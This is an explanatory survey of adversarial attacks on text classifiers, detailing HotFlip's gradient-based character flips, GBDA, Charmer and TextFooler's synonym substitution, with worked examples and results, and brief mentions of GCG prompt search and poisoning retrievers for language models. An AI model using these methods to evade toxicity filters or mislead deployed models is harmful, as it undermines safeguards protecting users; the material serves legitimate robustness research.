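# Text adversarial attacks on single inputs: HotFlip, TextFooler and TextAttack, and how they differ from universal attacks

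## What it means to attack a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels email as junk or legitimate, and a sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. Most classifiers learn from thousands of texts that people have labelled. Since 2004, researchers have shown that a small, deliberate change to a text can make many kinds of classifier give the wrong label, even though a human reader would still give the right one. The altered text is called an adversarial example, the change is called a perturbation, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

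### From text to scores

A text classifier is a function F from texts to labels. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are characters, pieces of words or whole words, depending on the model. Each token then becomes a list of numbers. The simplest is a one-hot vector, which has one position for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 everywhere else. For example, *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) attacks a model that represents the letter "c" as (0, 0, 1, 0, ..., 0).

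One-hot vectors carry no information about meaning, since any two are equally far apart. Most word-level models therefore replace each one with an embedding, a shorter list of real numbers that tends to place words with similar uses near each other. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 128 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The network computes a score for each label, usually a probability, from the sequence of embeddings and predicts the label with the highest score.

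The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the model's scores for input x fit the correct label y. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes showing how fast the loss would change if each parameter or input value changed slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input and raise the loss.

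### When a changed text counts as an adversarial example

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the definition as two conditions. A text X_adv is a valid adversarial example for the original X if

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is some measure of similarity between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put it more generally. They have a goal function, which is true when the attack has achieved its aim, and a set of constraints, each of which the perturbed text must pass. They also start only from inputs that the victim model gets right. Without that condition a changed prediction might simply be a correction.

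Neither version includes the correct label of the new text. The attacker wants that label to stay the same (label preservation) and uses similarity only as a stand-in for it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an easy case where the stand-in fails. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" leaves four of the five words intact, but the classifier should change its answer. Requiring the meaning to stay the same does not always preserve the label either. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The choice of similarity measure and threshold ε therefore matters a good deal, since a lax threshold can raise an attack's success rate even when the victim model is no weaker.

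### Why text is harder than images

The modern form of the idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image with a change that people can hardly perceive. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a picture x and its adversarial version x̃ look identical to the human eye and the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between them is very small. This is possible because an attacker can change the brightness of every pixel at once, each by a tiny amount. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack on images, adds ε · sign(∇ₓJ) to the image, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss J.

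Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because a token is either "film" or some other token. The gradient generally points towards a place in the embedding space where no word lies. Papernot and colleagues had this problem when they moved from images to reviews. They worked around it by choosing the dictionary word whose direction from the original word in that space best matched the signs of the change they wanted. By changing an average of about 9 words in reviews of about 71 words, they made their classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews. But the method didn't ensure that the changed reviews made sense. It turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into a sentence that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

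Liang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method directly to the characters of a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle. The predicted label changed from means of transportation to company, but the altered text began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec". Changing only the few characters with the largest gradients kept the text closer to English ("purboce matorcycle"), but any reader would still notice the errors.

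Morris and colleagues point out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Lookalike characters, such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l, come closest to an exception, but Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) observe in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that such swaps tend to be either nearly invisible or very obvious, depending partly on the font. An attacker therefore needs some other reason to call a change harmless, perhaps that readers will correct the typo without effort or that the new word means the same as the old one, and these claims about readers have to be checked.

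Because text is discrete, the attack is also a search problem. Suppose each word of a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements. Each word can also stay unchanged, so the review has 51²⁰ possible versions, or roughly 10³⁴. Constraints rule out many of them, and the rest form the search space, which is still too large for any attacker to try in full.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker wants

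The attacker's search method depends on their access to the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. With soft-label access, the attacker can only submit texts and get the scores back. Each submission is a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes. Jin and colleagues work in the soft-label setting.

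Hard-label access is narrower still, because the attacker sees only the predicted label. Most single changes to a text do not change the label, so the attacker usually cannot tell whether a change helped a little or not at all. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied this case early on, with an attacker who can learn only whether a spam filter would block a given message. Papers often use "black-box" for both soft-label and hard-label access, which can make two attacks look more comparable than they are.

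Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, defend white-box access, which may seem unrealistic, as a worst-case test that gives an empirical upper bound on how far an attack can degrade the system. They also doubt that any attacker is completely ignorant of the system. Someone who attacks a classifier knows what task it performs, and so has a fair idea of what its training data looked like and which edits might matter. The attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target. This works when perturbations transfer, meaning that those found on one model also fool another.

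Attackers also differ in the error they are after. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. In terms of loss, as Roth and colleagues explain, the untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss on the true label and the targeted attacker tries to lower the loss on the chosen label. With two labels these come to the same thing. With four news topics they do not. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township, and the prediction moved from World to Sci/Tech. For an untargeted attack, Business would have done just as well. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on a specific set of inputs, whatever the error. Most work on text uses it for the label.)

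### One text or every text

The main distinction here is how many inputs one perturbation must work on. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labels the phrase negative with 100% confidence. This attack is instance-specific because it searched for a change to this one text. Nothing in the result suggests that "spotless" would have the same effect in another review, so the attack has to run a new search for each one.

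A universal attack searches for one perturbation to use on every input. The name goes back to *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which presented a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier fail on most natural images. For text, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, put the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of every positive review in a test set, which cut the victim model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They had excluded words that express sentiment, so the effect did not come from adding openly negative words. A fixed sequence of this kind is called a trigger. Once it is known, anyone can put it in front of a new review without querying the victim model first.

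Universality is a matter of degree, since the model still classified 29.1% of the positive reviews correctly with the trigger in place. It is also different from transfer, which is whether an attack works on other models rather than on other inputs.

### Test sets and scores

The same few collections of labelled text recur throughout this research. Four of them test sentiment:

- MR consists of single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long on average.
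- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also holds sentences from film reviews, and most attacks use its version with two labels.
- IMDB has whole film reviews, with an average of 215 words.
- Yelp has customer reviews with an average of 152 words; one or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive.

In AG's News, the classifier must label the topic of a short news item as World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. SNLI contains pairs of sentences based on image captions, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI has the same task but more varied text, including transcribed speech, fiction and government reports.

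Text length matters when comparing results across these datasets. Jin and colleagues report that the average SNLI text has 8 words, so replacing one word changes an eighth of it. In an average IMDB review, replacing one word changes less than half a percent of the text, and the attacker has over two hundred words to choose from.

Most victim models in the early studies are convolutional networks, LSTMs or BERT. Convolutional networks detect patterns in short runs of neighbouring tokens. LSTMs process tokens in order and keep a memory of earlier ones. BERT is a larger network, pre-trained on a lot of general text before it is fine-tuned for a particular task. The version Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters.

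Papers report the outcome in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a working perturbation. After-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy once every successful perturbation is applied. If a classifier is right on 90 of 100 reviews and an attack on those 90 succeeds 72 times, the success rate is 80% and the after-attack accuracy is 18%. Both figures depend on the constraints, and neither measures whether a perturbation that works on one review would work on another.

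### From spam filters to neural networks

Both kinds of attack were studied on spam filters before they were tried on neural networks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game and worked out, for each message, the minimal set of changes that would get it past a filter whose workings the spammer knew completely. In today's terms, that is an instance-specific, white-box attack. A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek came closer to a universal attack by building lists of words typical of legitimate email that a spammer could add to any message. Without any feedback from the filter, 150 words or fewer were enough to get half of the blocked spam through, and 30 were enough if the spammer could send test messages first. Attacks on neural text classifiers followed about a decade later, starting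 with Papernot and colleagues in 2016. In February 2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, by Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, showed that a deployed system was also vulnerable. Writing "idiiot" for "idiot" in one comment lowered its toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and an edit that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on that word in another. (*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since.) Also in 2017, Liang and colleagues used insertions and misspellings, while *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* added distracting sentences to paragraphs without trying to preserve the text's meaning. Most of these attacks relied on hand-made tricks or rough heuristics to choose their edits. In December 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, which uses a single gradient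 computation to estimate which character in a text to change, and to what.

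## HotFlip: choosing a change from the gradient

A news item of 200 characters, in an alphabet of 70, has 13,800 possible single-character replacements. An attacker could run the victim model on all of them and keep the one that raises the loss most. HotFlip instead estimates how each replacement would change the loss, using one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The estimates are rough, and much of the later work on gradient attacks either corrects them or adapts them to models that don't read text character by character.

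### The flip derivative

For real text, the one-hot input contains only zeros and ones, but the network's formulas accept any number. The gradient therefore has an entry for every character at every position, including characters that the text does not have there. The entry for "P" in the fourth position of "mood" is the rate at which the loss would rise if the 0 for "P" were increased slightly.

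Flipping character a to character b at position j lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. Written as a vector v, the change is −1 for a, +1 for b and 0 everywhere else in the text. The first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line in the direction of v, so the rise is the dot product of the gradient and v:

J(x + v, y) − J(x, y) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a),

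where gⱼ(c) is the gradient entry for character c at position j. Ebrahimi and colleagues compute this difference for every position and every replacement, and take the largest.

Suppose the victim model's input is "mood" and the gradient has these entries for the last two positions. The numbers are invented, and the alphabet has only four letters.

| Position | Current letter | d | l | o | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
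| 3 | o | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | d | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Changing the "d" to "P" has an estimated effect of 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, the largest of the six possible flips. The largest entry is 0.7, for "P" in the third position, but the "o" already there has an entry of 0.6, so that flip would gain only 0.1. For comparison, the real flip from "mood" to "mooP" in the Soweto story cut the model's probability for World from 57% to at most 5%, which raised the loss from about 0.56 to at least 3.

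The same estimate works for whole tokens. If e(a) and e(b) are the embeddings of the old and new token, the estimated rise is (e(b) − e(a)) · ∇ₑJ. Some attacks omit the old token's term. *CamoDocs* (2026), which plants misleading documents for language models to retrieve, ranks candidates by e(b) · ∇ₑJ alone. This doesn't change the ranking when all the candidates are for one position, because the old token's term is the same for each of them. Across positions, it can pick the wrong flip, as going by the 0.7 in the table would.

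### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip gives every word a fixed number of character slots and fills the unused ones with padding, so it can treat an insertion or deletion as a chain of flips. Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" takes two flips, because the "t" becomes "!" and the padding after it becomes "t". Deleting the first letter of "lowered" takes seven, because every later letter moves one slot to the left and the slot that held the final "d" becomes padding. HotFlip estimates the rise in loss by adding up the differences for all the flips in the chain.

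A chain's total can be large just because it adds up many flips, so HotFlip divides each total by the length of the change vector. Every flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so the vector for a chain of N flips has length √(2N). Suppose that deleting the "o" from "actor", a chain of two flips, has a total of 1.2. Dividing by √4 gives 0.6. A single flip with an estimate of 1.1 scores 1.1/√2, or about 0.78, so HotFlip chooses it over the deletion despite its smaller total.

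### Several changes at once

One flip is often not enough, and the gradient of the original text is no longer accurate once the text changes. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each text it has kept, adds the estimate for each possible next change to that text's running score, and keeps the b best results. After r steps, each text has at most r changes. With b = 1, this is a greedy search, which makes the change with the best estimate at every step.

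The beam search needs b forward and b backward passes per step, or O(br) of each over r steps. Testing the exact loss of every candidate would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With b = 10, r = 5, L = 200 and |V| = 70, the beam search needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while exact testing needs 700,000 forward passes. HotFlip has to repeat its search from scratch for each new text. *White-to-Black* (2019) tried to avoid this by training a second model to imitate HotFlip.

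### Where the estimate goes wrong

A derivative describes a very small step, but a flip is always a full step from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss can be very inaccurate if the loss curves along the way. The problem is worse with whole tokens, whose embeddings can be far apart. For this reason, *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, only considers candidates whose embeddings are near the current token's.

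*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tested the accuracy of this estimate by comparing the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with their true ranking. The attacked models were dense retrievers, which find passages for a search query by comparing vectors. The gradient's top-ranked token was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore a poor way to pick the single best token but a fairly good way to reduce tens of thousands of tokens to a short list. Many attacks since HotFlip use it that way, then run the model on the listed candidates to get their exact losses.

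A shortlist of the changes ranked highest by the gradient estimate can still miss many useful ones. *ADAPT* (2026) examined this estimate in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a descendant of HotFlip that searches for prompts for large language models. The top-ranked tokens produced a disproportionate share of the improvements, but many other improvements came from tokens spread almost evenly through the middle of the ranking. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued others that would have helped.

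A model's owner can also make the gradient misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network to give every label the same score while producing large gradients on irrelevant words, and merged it with a BERT classifier. On sentiment, the merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but its gradients were large on stop words such as "the" and "of", or on the first word of the text, depending on how they had trained the facade. Because HotFlip follows the gradients, it rarely changed the words that mattered to the prediction. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because the model may be just as easy to fool with a method that ignores gradients.

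### Results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, which uses a convolutional network to build a representation of each word from its characters, then passes these representations to an LSTM. The search used a beam of 10 and could change up to 10% of an item's characters. To avoid changing the meaning, they did not let the search produce a word already in the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon".

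The HotFlip experiments attacked a tenth of the test set and varied how confident the model had to be in its wrong answer for an attack to count as a success. Beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items even when the required confidence was 0.9. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and random character changes chosen without gradients did worse than either.

At a confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. That is about eight characters in a 200-character item, so the paper's one-letter examples have fewer changes than is typical. Human readers still classified the altered items almost as well as the originals. About 80% of the changes were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. In a separate run on the full test set, with flips only and no confidence requirement, the attack had a success rate of 98.16%.

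Part of the explanation is how the victim model represents misspelled words. A word-level model replaces every unknown word with the same "unknown" token. A character-level model builds a representation from the letters it receives, and a typo can put that representation close to an unrelated word. After one flip, "local" became "loral", whose nearest neighbours were "moral" and "coral", and "talk" became "taln", close to "tall", "tale" and "talent". The classifier seems to treat such typos as different words, although a reader would correct them from context.

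These results are now mainly of historical interest. The victim was a small network from before BERT, and most later classifiers read larger tokens.

### From letters to words

HotFlip needs only one adjustment to attack a word-level model, which is to take the gradient for one-hot word vectors. The difficulty is that swapping a word is much more likely to change the meaning than misspelling it. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore imposed three constraints:

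- The embeddings of the old and new word must have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The attack may not replace stop words, or swap a word for another form of itself.

HotFlip attacked a convolutional network trained on SST and found only 41 adversarial examples that changed one or two words. These made up 2% of the test sentences the model had classified correctly. In one, from a scathing review that called "enigma" a good name for the film, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the prediction.

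HotFlip concludes that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. But the figure reflects the constraints at least as much as the models' robustness. Few words have a neighbour with a similarity above 0.8, and fewer have one that is also the same part of speech. In a short sentence, that may leave the gradient only a handful of candidates to choose from, none of which raises the loss by much. The limit of two changed words is also tight. An attack with a lower similarity threshold or more changes allowed might have succeeded far more often against the same network.

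### Gradient attacks on transformers

BERT and most later language models are transformers, which usually take whole words or pieces of words as input. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that HotFlip's character version can't be used on such models. "Mood" might be one token and "mooP" two or three, so the gradient has no entry for turning a "d" into a "P".

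Swapping whole tokens by HotFlip's formula still works, but *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced an alternative called GBDA. It gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the corresponding average of the embeddings. For example, a position that is 90% "camel" and 10% "animal" becomes 0.9 · e(camel) + 0.1 · e(animal). Because these probabilities can change by tiny amounts, ordinary gradient descent can adjust all the positions together.

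The risk is that the attack will find a blend of tokens that fools the model but matches no real text. GBDA reduces this risk with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. If Θᵢⱼ is the adjustable score of token j at position i, its weight in the average is proportional to

exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T),

where gᵢⱼ is random noise and T is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the noise varies which token that is. The model therefore mostly sees inputs close to real text during the search. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the attacker draws up to 100 actual texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one that the model gets wrong.

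GBDA minimises the sum of three terms. The first falls as the model moves towards a wrong label, the second (the fluency term) penalises text that has low probability under a language model, and the third penalises distance from the original meaning. Without the fluency term, the attack turned "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" into "Turkey a step closer to Uber".

On 1,000 test inputs per dataset, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, taking about 20 seconds per text. Probabilities found by a search on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also worked against BERT. Texts drawn from them cut its accuracy on AG's News to 8.8%, and attacking BERT this way required only its predicted labels.

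Some of these successes are doubtful. In one MultiNLI pair, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available, and the second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and BERT's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. Entailment seems reasonable for the new sentence, but it still counts as an error.

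Success rates also depend heavily on the attack's settings. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran GBDA with its default settings on a BERT model for AG's News, it succeeded on only 42% of texts, whereas the original figures imply about 97%. Both teams took their BERT models from the TextAttack library, but the average similarity between texts before and after the attack was 0.93 in the re-run and 0.82 in the original experiment. The re-run therefore probably restricted the attack to smaller changes in wording.

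GBDA also cannot insert or delete tokens, only replace them. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) adapted Gumbel-softmax to spelling changes. Its attack, CWBA, splits vulnerable words into smaller tokens and uses gradients to search for replacements, with added terms that keep the new word similar to the original in appearance and length.

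### Character attacks since 2024

The strongest results on characters in this line of work come from an attack that uses no gradients at all. Charmer, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, first puts a space at each position in turn, including the gaps between characters, and measures how much the loss changes. It then tries every available character at the 20 most sensitive positions, keeps the change with the highest loss, and repeats until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. (Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had used a similar two-stage search to bring a character-level convolutional network down to chance with five changed characters.)

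The table compares Charmer with three gradient attacks on BERT, all run by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. TextGrad is a faster successor to GBDA. "Edits" is the average number of character insertions, deletions and replacements.

| Attack | AG's News: success | Edits | Seconds per text | SST: success | Edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 42.1% | 17.8 | 13.9 | 83.4% | 12.2 | 9.3 |
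| TextGrad | 85.9% | 55.4 | 8.0 | 94.0% | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| CWBA | 86.7% | 15.7 | 174.2 | 72.9% | 8.6 | 33.8 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 | 100% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The edit counts slightly favor Charmer, since GBDA and TextGrad swap whole tokens and each swap changes several characters. The comparison with CWBA is fairer, and Charmer clearly does better, succeeding more often with fewer edits and in less time. The team also tried a gradient-based version of their own attack, which did worse. A faster variant of Charmer succeeded on 95.5% of SST sentences against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a much larger language model, with an average of 2.6 edits.

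HotFlip's original advantage was that it avoided exact tests, whereas Charmer runs many of them. An average SST sentence has about 214 positions to check, and trying 56 options at each of 20 positions adds 1,120 forward passes, so each edit takes roughly 1,330. On a modern graphics processor, which can run many texts at once, the whole attack still takes little more than a second. Avoiding exact tests therefore matters much less for short texts and small models than it did in 2017, although it still saves a lot of computation for long texts and models that are slow to run.

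One likely reason a few characters do so much damage is that they change the tokens, which are what the model reads. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) applied fixed edits to a fine-tuned model's inputs, with no search. An invisible space after every character made the model lose 72% of its right answers. Edits that left the tokens mostly intact did little damage; an invisible mark that reverses the direction of the text, for instance, made it lose 2.6%. These fixed edits were much heavier than Charmer's, which needs only one or two characters because it searches for the places where a change does the most damage.

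Gradients are still useful for finding such places. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses them only to pick the most influential words in a question. Its attack then makes random typing errors in those words, such as a doubled letter or a neighbouring key, computes the exact loss for each version, and keeps the best. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one edit lowered the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. Four edits lowered it to 27.1%, compared with 39.2% for four random typos, so most of the drop came from the choice of edits. The model generates answers in this task, but the search would work in the same way on a classifier.

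*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) also found that gradient-based attacks were more effective, reducing the accuracy of CaMeLBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, by 36%, compared with 10% for attacks that simply edited the text. HotFlip's formula is now used for much more than attacking classifiers. Researchers have reused it to find universal triggers, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to alter a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from copying it.

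*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace. It ranks the words of each tweet by gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass however long the tweet is, and then replaces the top words with synonyms. The attack succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets that BERT had labelled negative, changing two words on average, and lowered the model's overall accuracy from 80.33% to 70.29%. The success criterion is loose, because it includes tweets for which the model's confidence in "negative" merely fell below 0.5. Some replacements also read badly, such as "awesomely iffy" for "pretty bad quality". The rest of the procedure comes from TextFooler, which ranks words without gradients.

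## TextFooler: replacing the most important words with near-synonyms

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, replaces whole words with words of similar meaning and needs only the victim model's scores. It ranks the words of a text by how much the model depends on each one, then replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. Its limits are looser than those of HotFlip's word-level attack because it accepts replacements less similar to the original words and continues until the prediction changes or it has no words left to try.

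### Ranking the words

To measure a word's importance, TextFooler deletes it and queries the victim model with the rest of the text. Let F_Y(X) be the model's score for the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still predicts Y, the importance of w is the drop in Y's score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the prediction to some other label Z, the formula adds the rise in Z's score:

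I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

When there are only two labels and their probabilities sum to 1, Z gains what Y loses, so the second formula doubles the drop. Suppose the correct label starts at 0.9. A word whose deletion lowers it to 0.55 has an importance of 0.35, while one whose deletion lowers it to 0.4 has an importance of 1.0. With two labels, any word whose deletion changes the prediction ranks above all the others.

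The released code replaces each word with a placeholder for unknown words instead of deleting it, as a user on GitHub pointed out. Someone replied that they had tried both methods and found no obvious difference.

TextFooler then removes stop words from the ranking, mainly to protect the grammar. The list, which TextAttack copied from the released code, has about 250 entries. It includes "not", "no", "never" and "cannot" as well as words like "the" and "of", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing its most obvious negation. But "hardly" isn't on the list. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on film reviews, it changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive.

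### Finding near-synonyms

Ordinary embeddings are a poor source of synonyms, because opposites often appear in similar contexts and so end up close together. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

TextFooler instead uses counter-fitted embeddings, a method from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. They took existing embeddings and adjusted them with 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from two dictionaries of word relations. If d = 1 − cos(u, w) is the distance between the vectors of two words, the adjustment minimises the sum of three penalties:

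- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d). It pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is d, which pulls the vectors together.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours in the original embeddings, the penalty is max(0, d_new − d_old). It discourages old neighbours from drifting apart, so that the new embeddings keep most of what the old ones had captured.

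After this adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler uses the adjusted version of another set of embeddings, Paragram. Counter-fitting raised the correlation between Paragram's similarities and human ratings of word pairs from 0.69 to 0.74. Some neighbours are still not synonyms. "Afford" can't replace "expensive" in a sentence, and the nearest neighbours of "British" in the adjusted GloVe embeddings include "London" and "BBC".

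For each word it wants to replace, TextFooler takes the 50 words with the nearest vectors and drops those whose cosine similarity to the original is below a cutoff. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report 0.5, and according to a comment in TextAttack's version of the attack, the released code and some test results both point to 0.5. A lower cutoff allows less similar replacements. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded more often than an earlier attack with a cutoff of 0.75 because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better.

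The next filter keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

### Checking the sentence and choosing a replacement

A good synonym can still be wrong in a particular sentence, so TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the versions before and after the change. For this it uses the network described in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which turns a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers. The network's training data came from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages, discussion forums and the sentence pairs in SNLI.

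Cer and colleagues measure the similarity of two sentences as 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between their vectors in radians. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.5. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, scores from the larger of the encoder's two versions had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings.

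TextFooler discards any candidate whose similarity score is below a threshold ε and queries the victim model with the rest. If any candidates change the prediction, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and the attack ends. If none does, it picks the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If no candidate lowers the score, TextFooler leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the prediction.

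TextFooler's search is greedy. It ranks the words by importance only once, on the original text, and never undoes a replacement, so an early swap stays in the final text even if the later swaps would have been enough without it.

### A worked example

Suppose the text is "the plot is slow and the jokes are stale", and the victim model assigns a probability of 0.92 to the negative label. (All the scores and candidates in this example are invented.) TextFooler queries the model once with the full sentence and then once with each of the nine versions that have one word removed.

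| Deleted word | Probability of negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| stale | 0.40 | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 |
| slow | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| jokes | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| the, is, and, the, are | 0.92 each | 0 |

The five words in the last row are stop words, so TextFooler drops them, although it has used five queries on them. It starts with "stale". Three candidates pass the filters: "old" gives a probability of 0.81, "outdated" 0.77 and "musty" 0.63. All three are above 0.5, so the prediction is still negative. TextFooler keeps "musty" because it lowers the probability most.

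It then tries to replace "slow" in the new sentence, with four candidates.

| Candidate for "slow" | Probability of negative | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| sluggish | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| lengthy | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| unhurried | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| gradual | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Both "unhurried" and "gradual" change the prediction. "Gradual" lowers the probability further, but "unhurried" keeps the sentence closer to the original, so TextFooler chooses it. The result is "the plot is unhurried and the jokes are musty". The attack changed two of the nine words and used 1 + 9 + 3 + 4 = 17 queries.

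A reader might find the new sentence less critical of the plot than the old one, but TextFooler checks for such differences only with its similarity scores.

### Results in 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each dataset. For classification, the victim models were a word-level convolutional network (WordCNN), a word-level LSTM (WordLSTM) and BERT. One dataset, Fake News, consists of long articles that the model must label as real or fake. The table shows the results for BERT. On SNLI, the attack changes only the second sentence of each pair.

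| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

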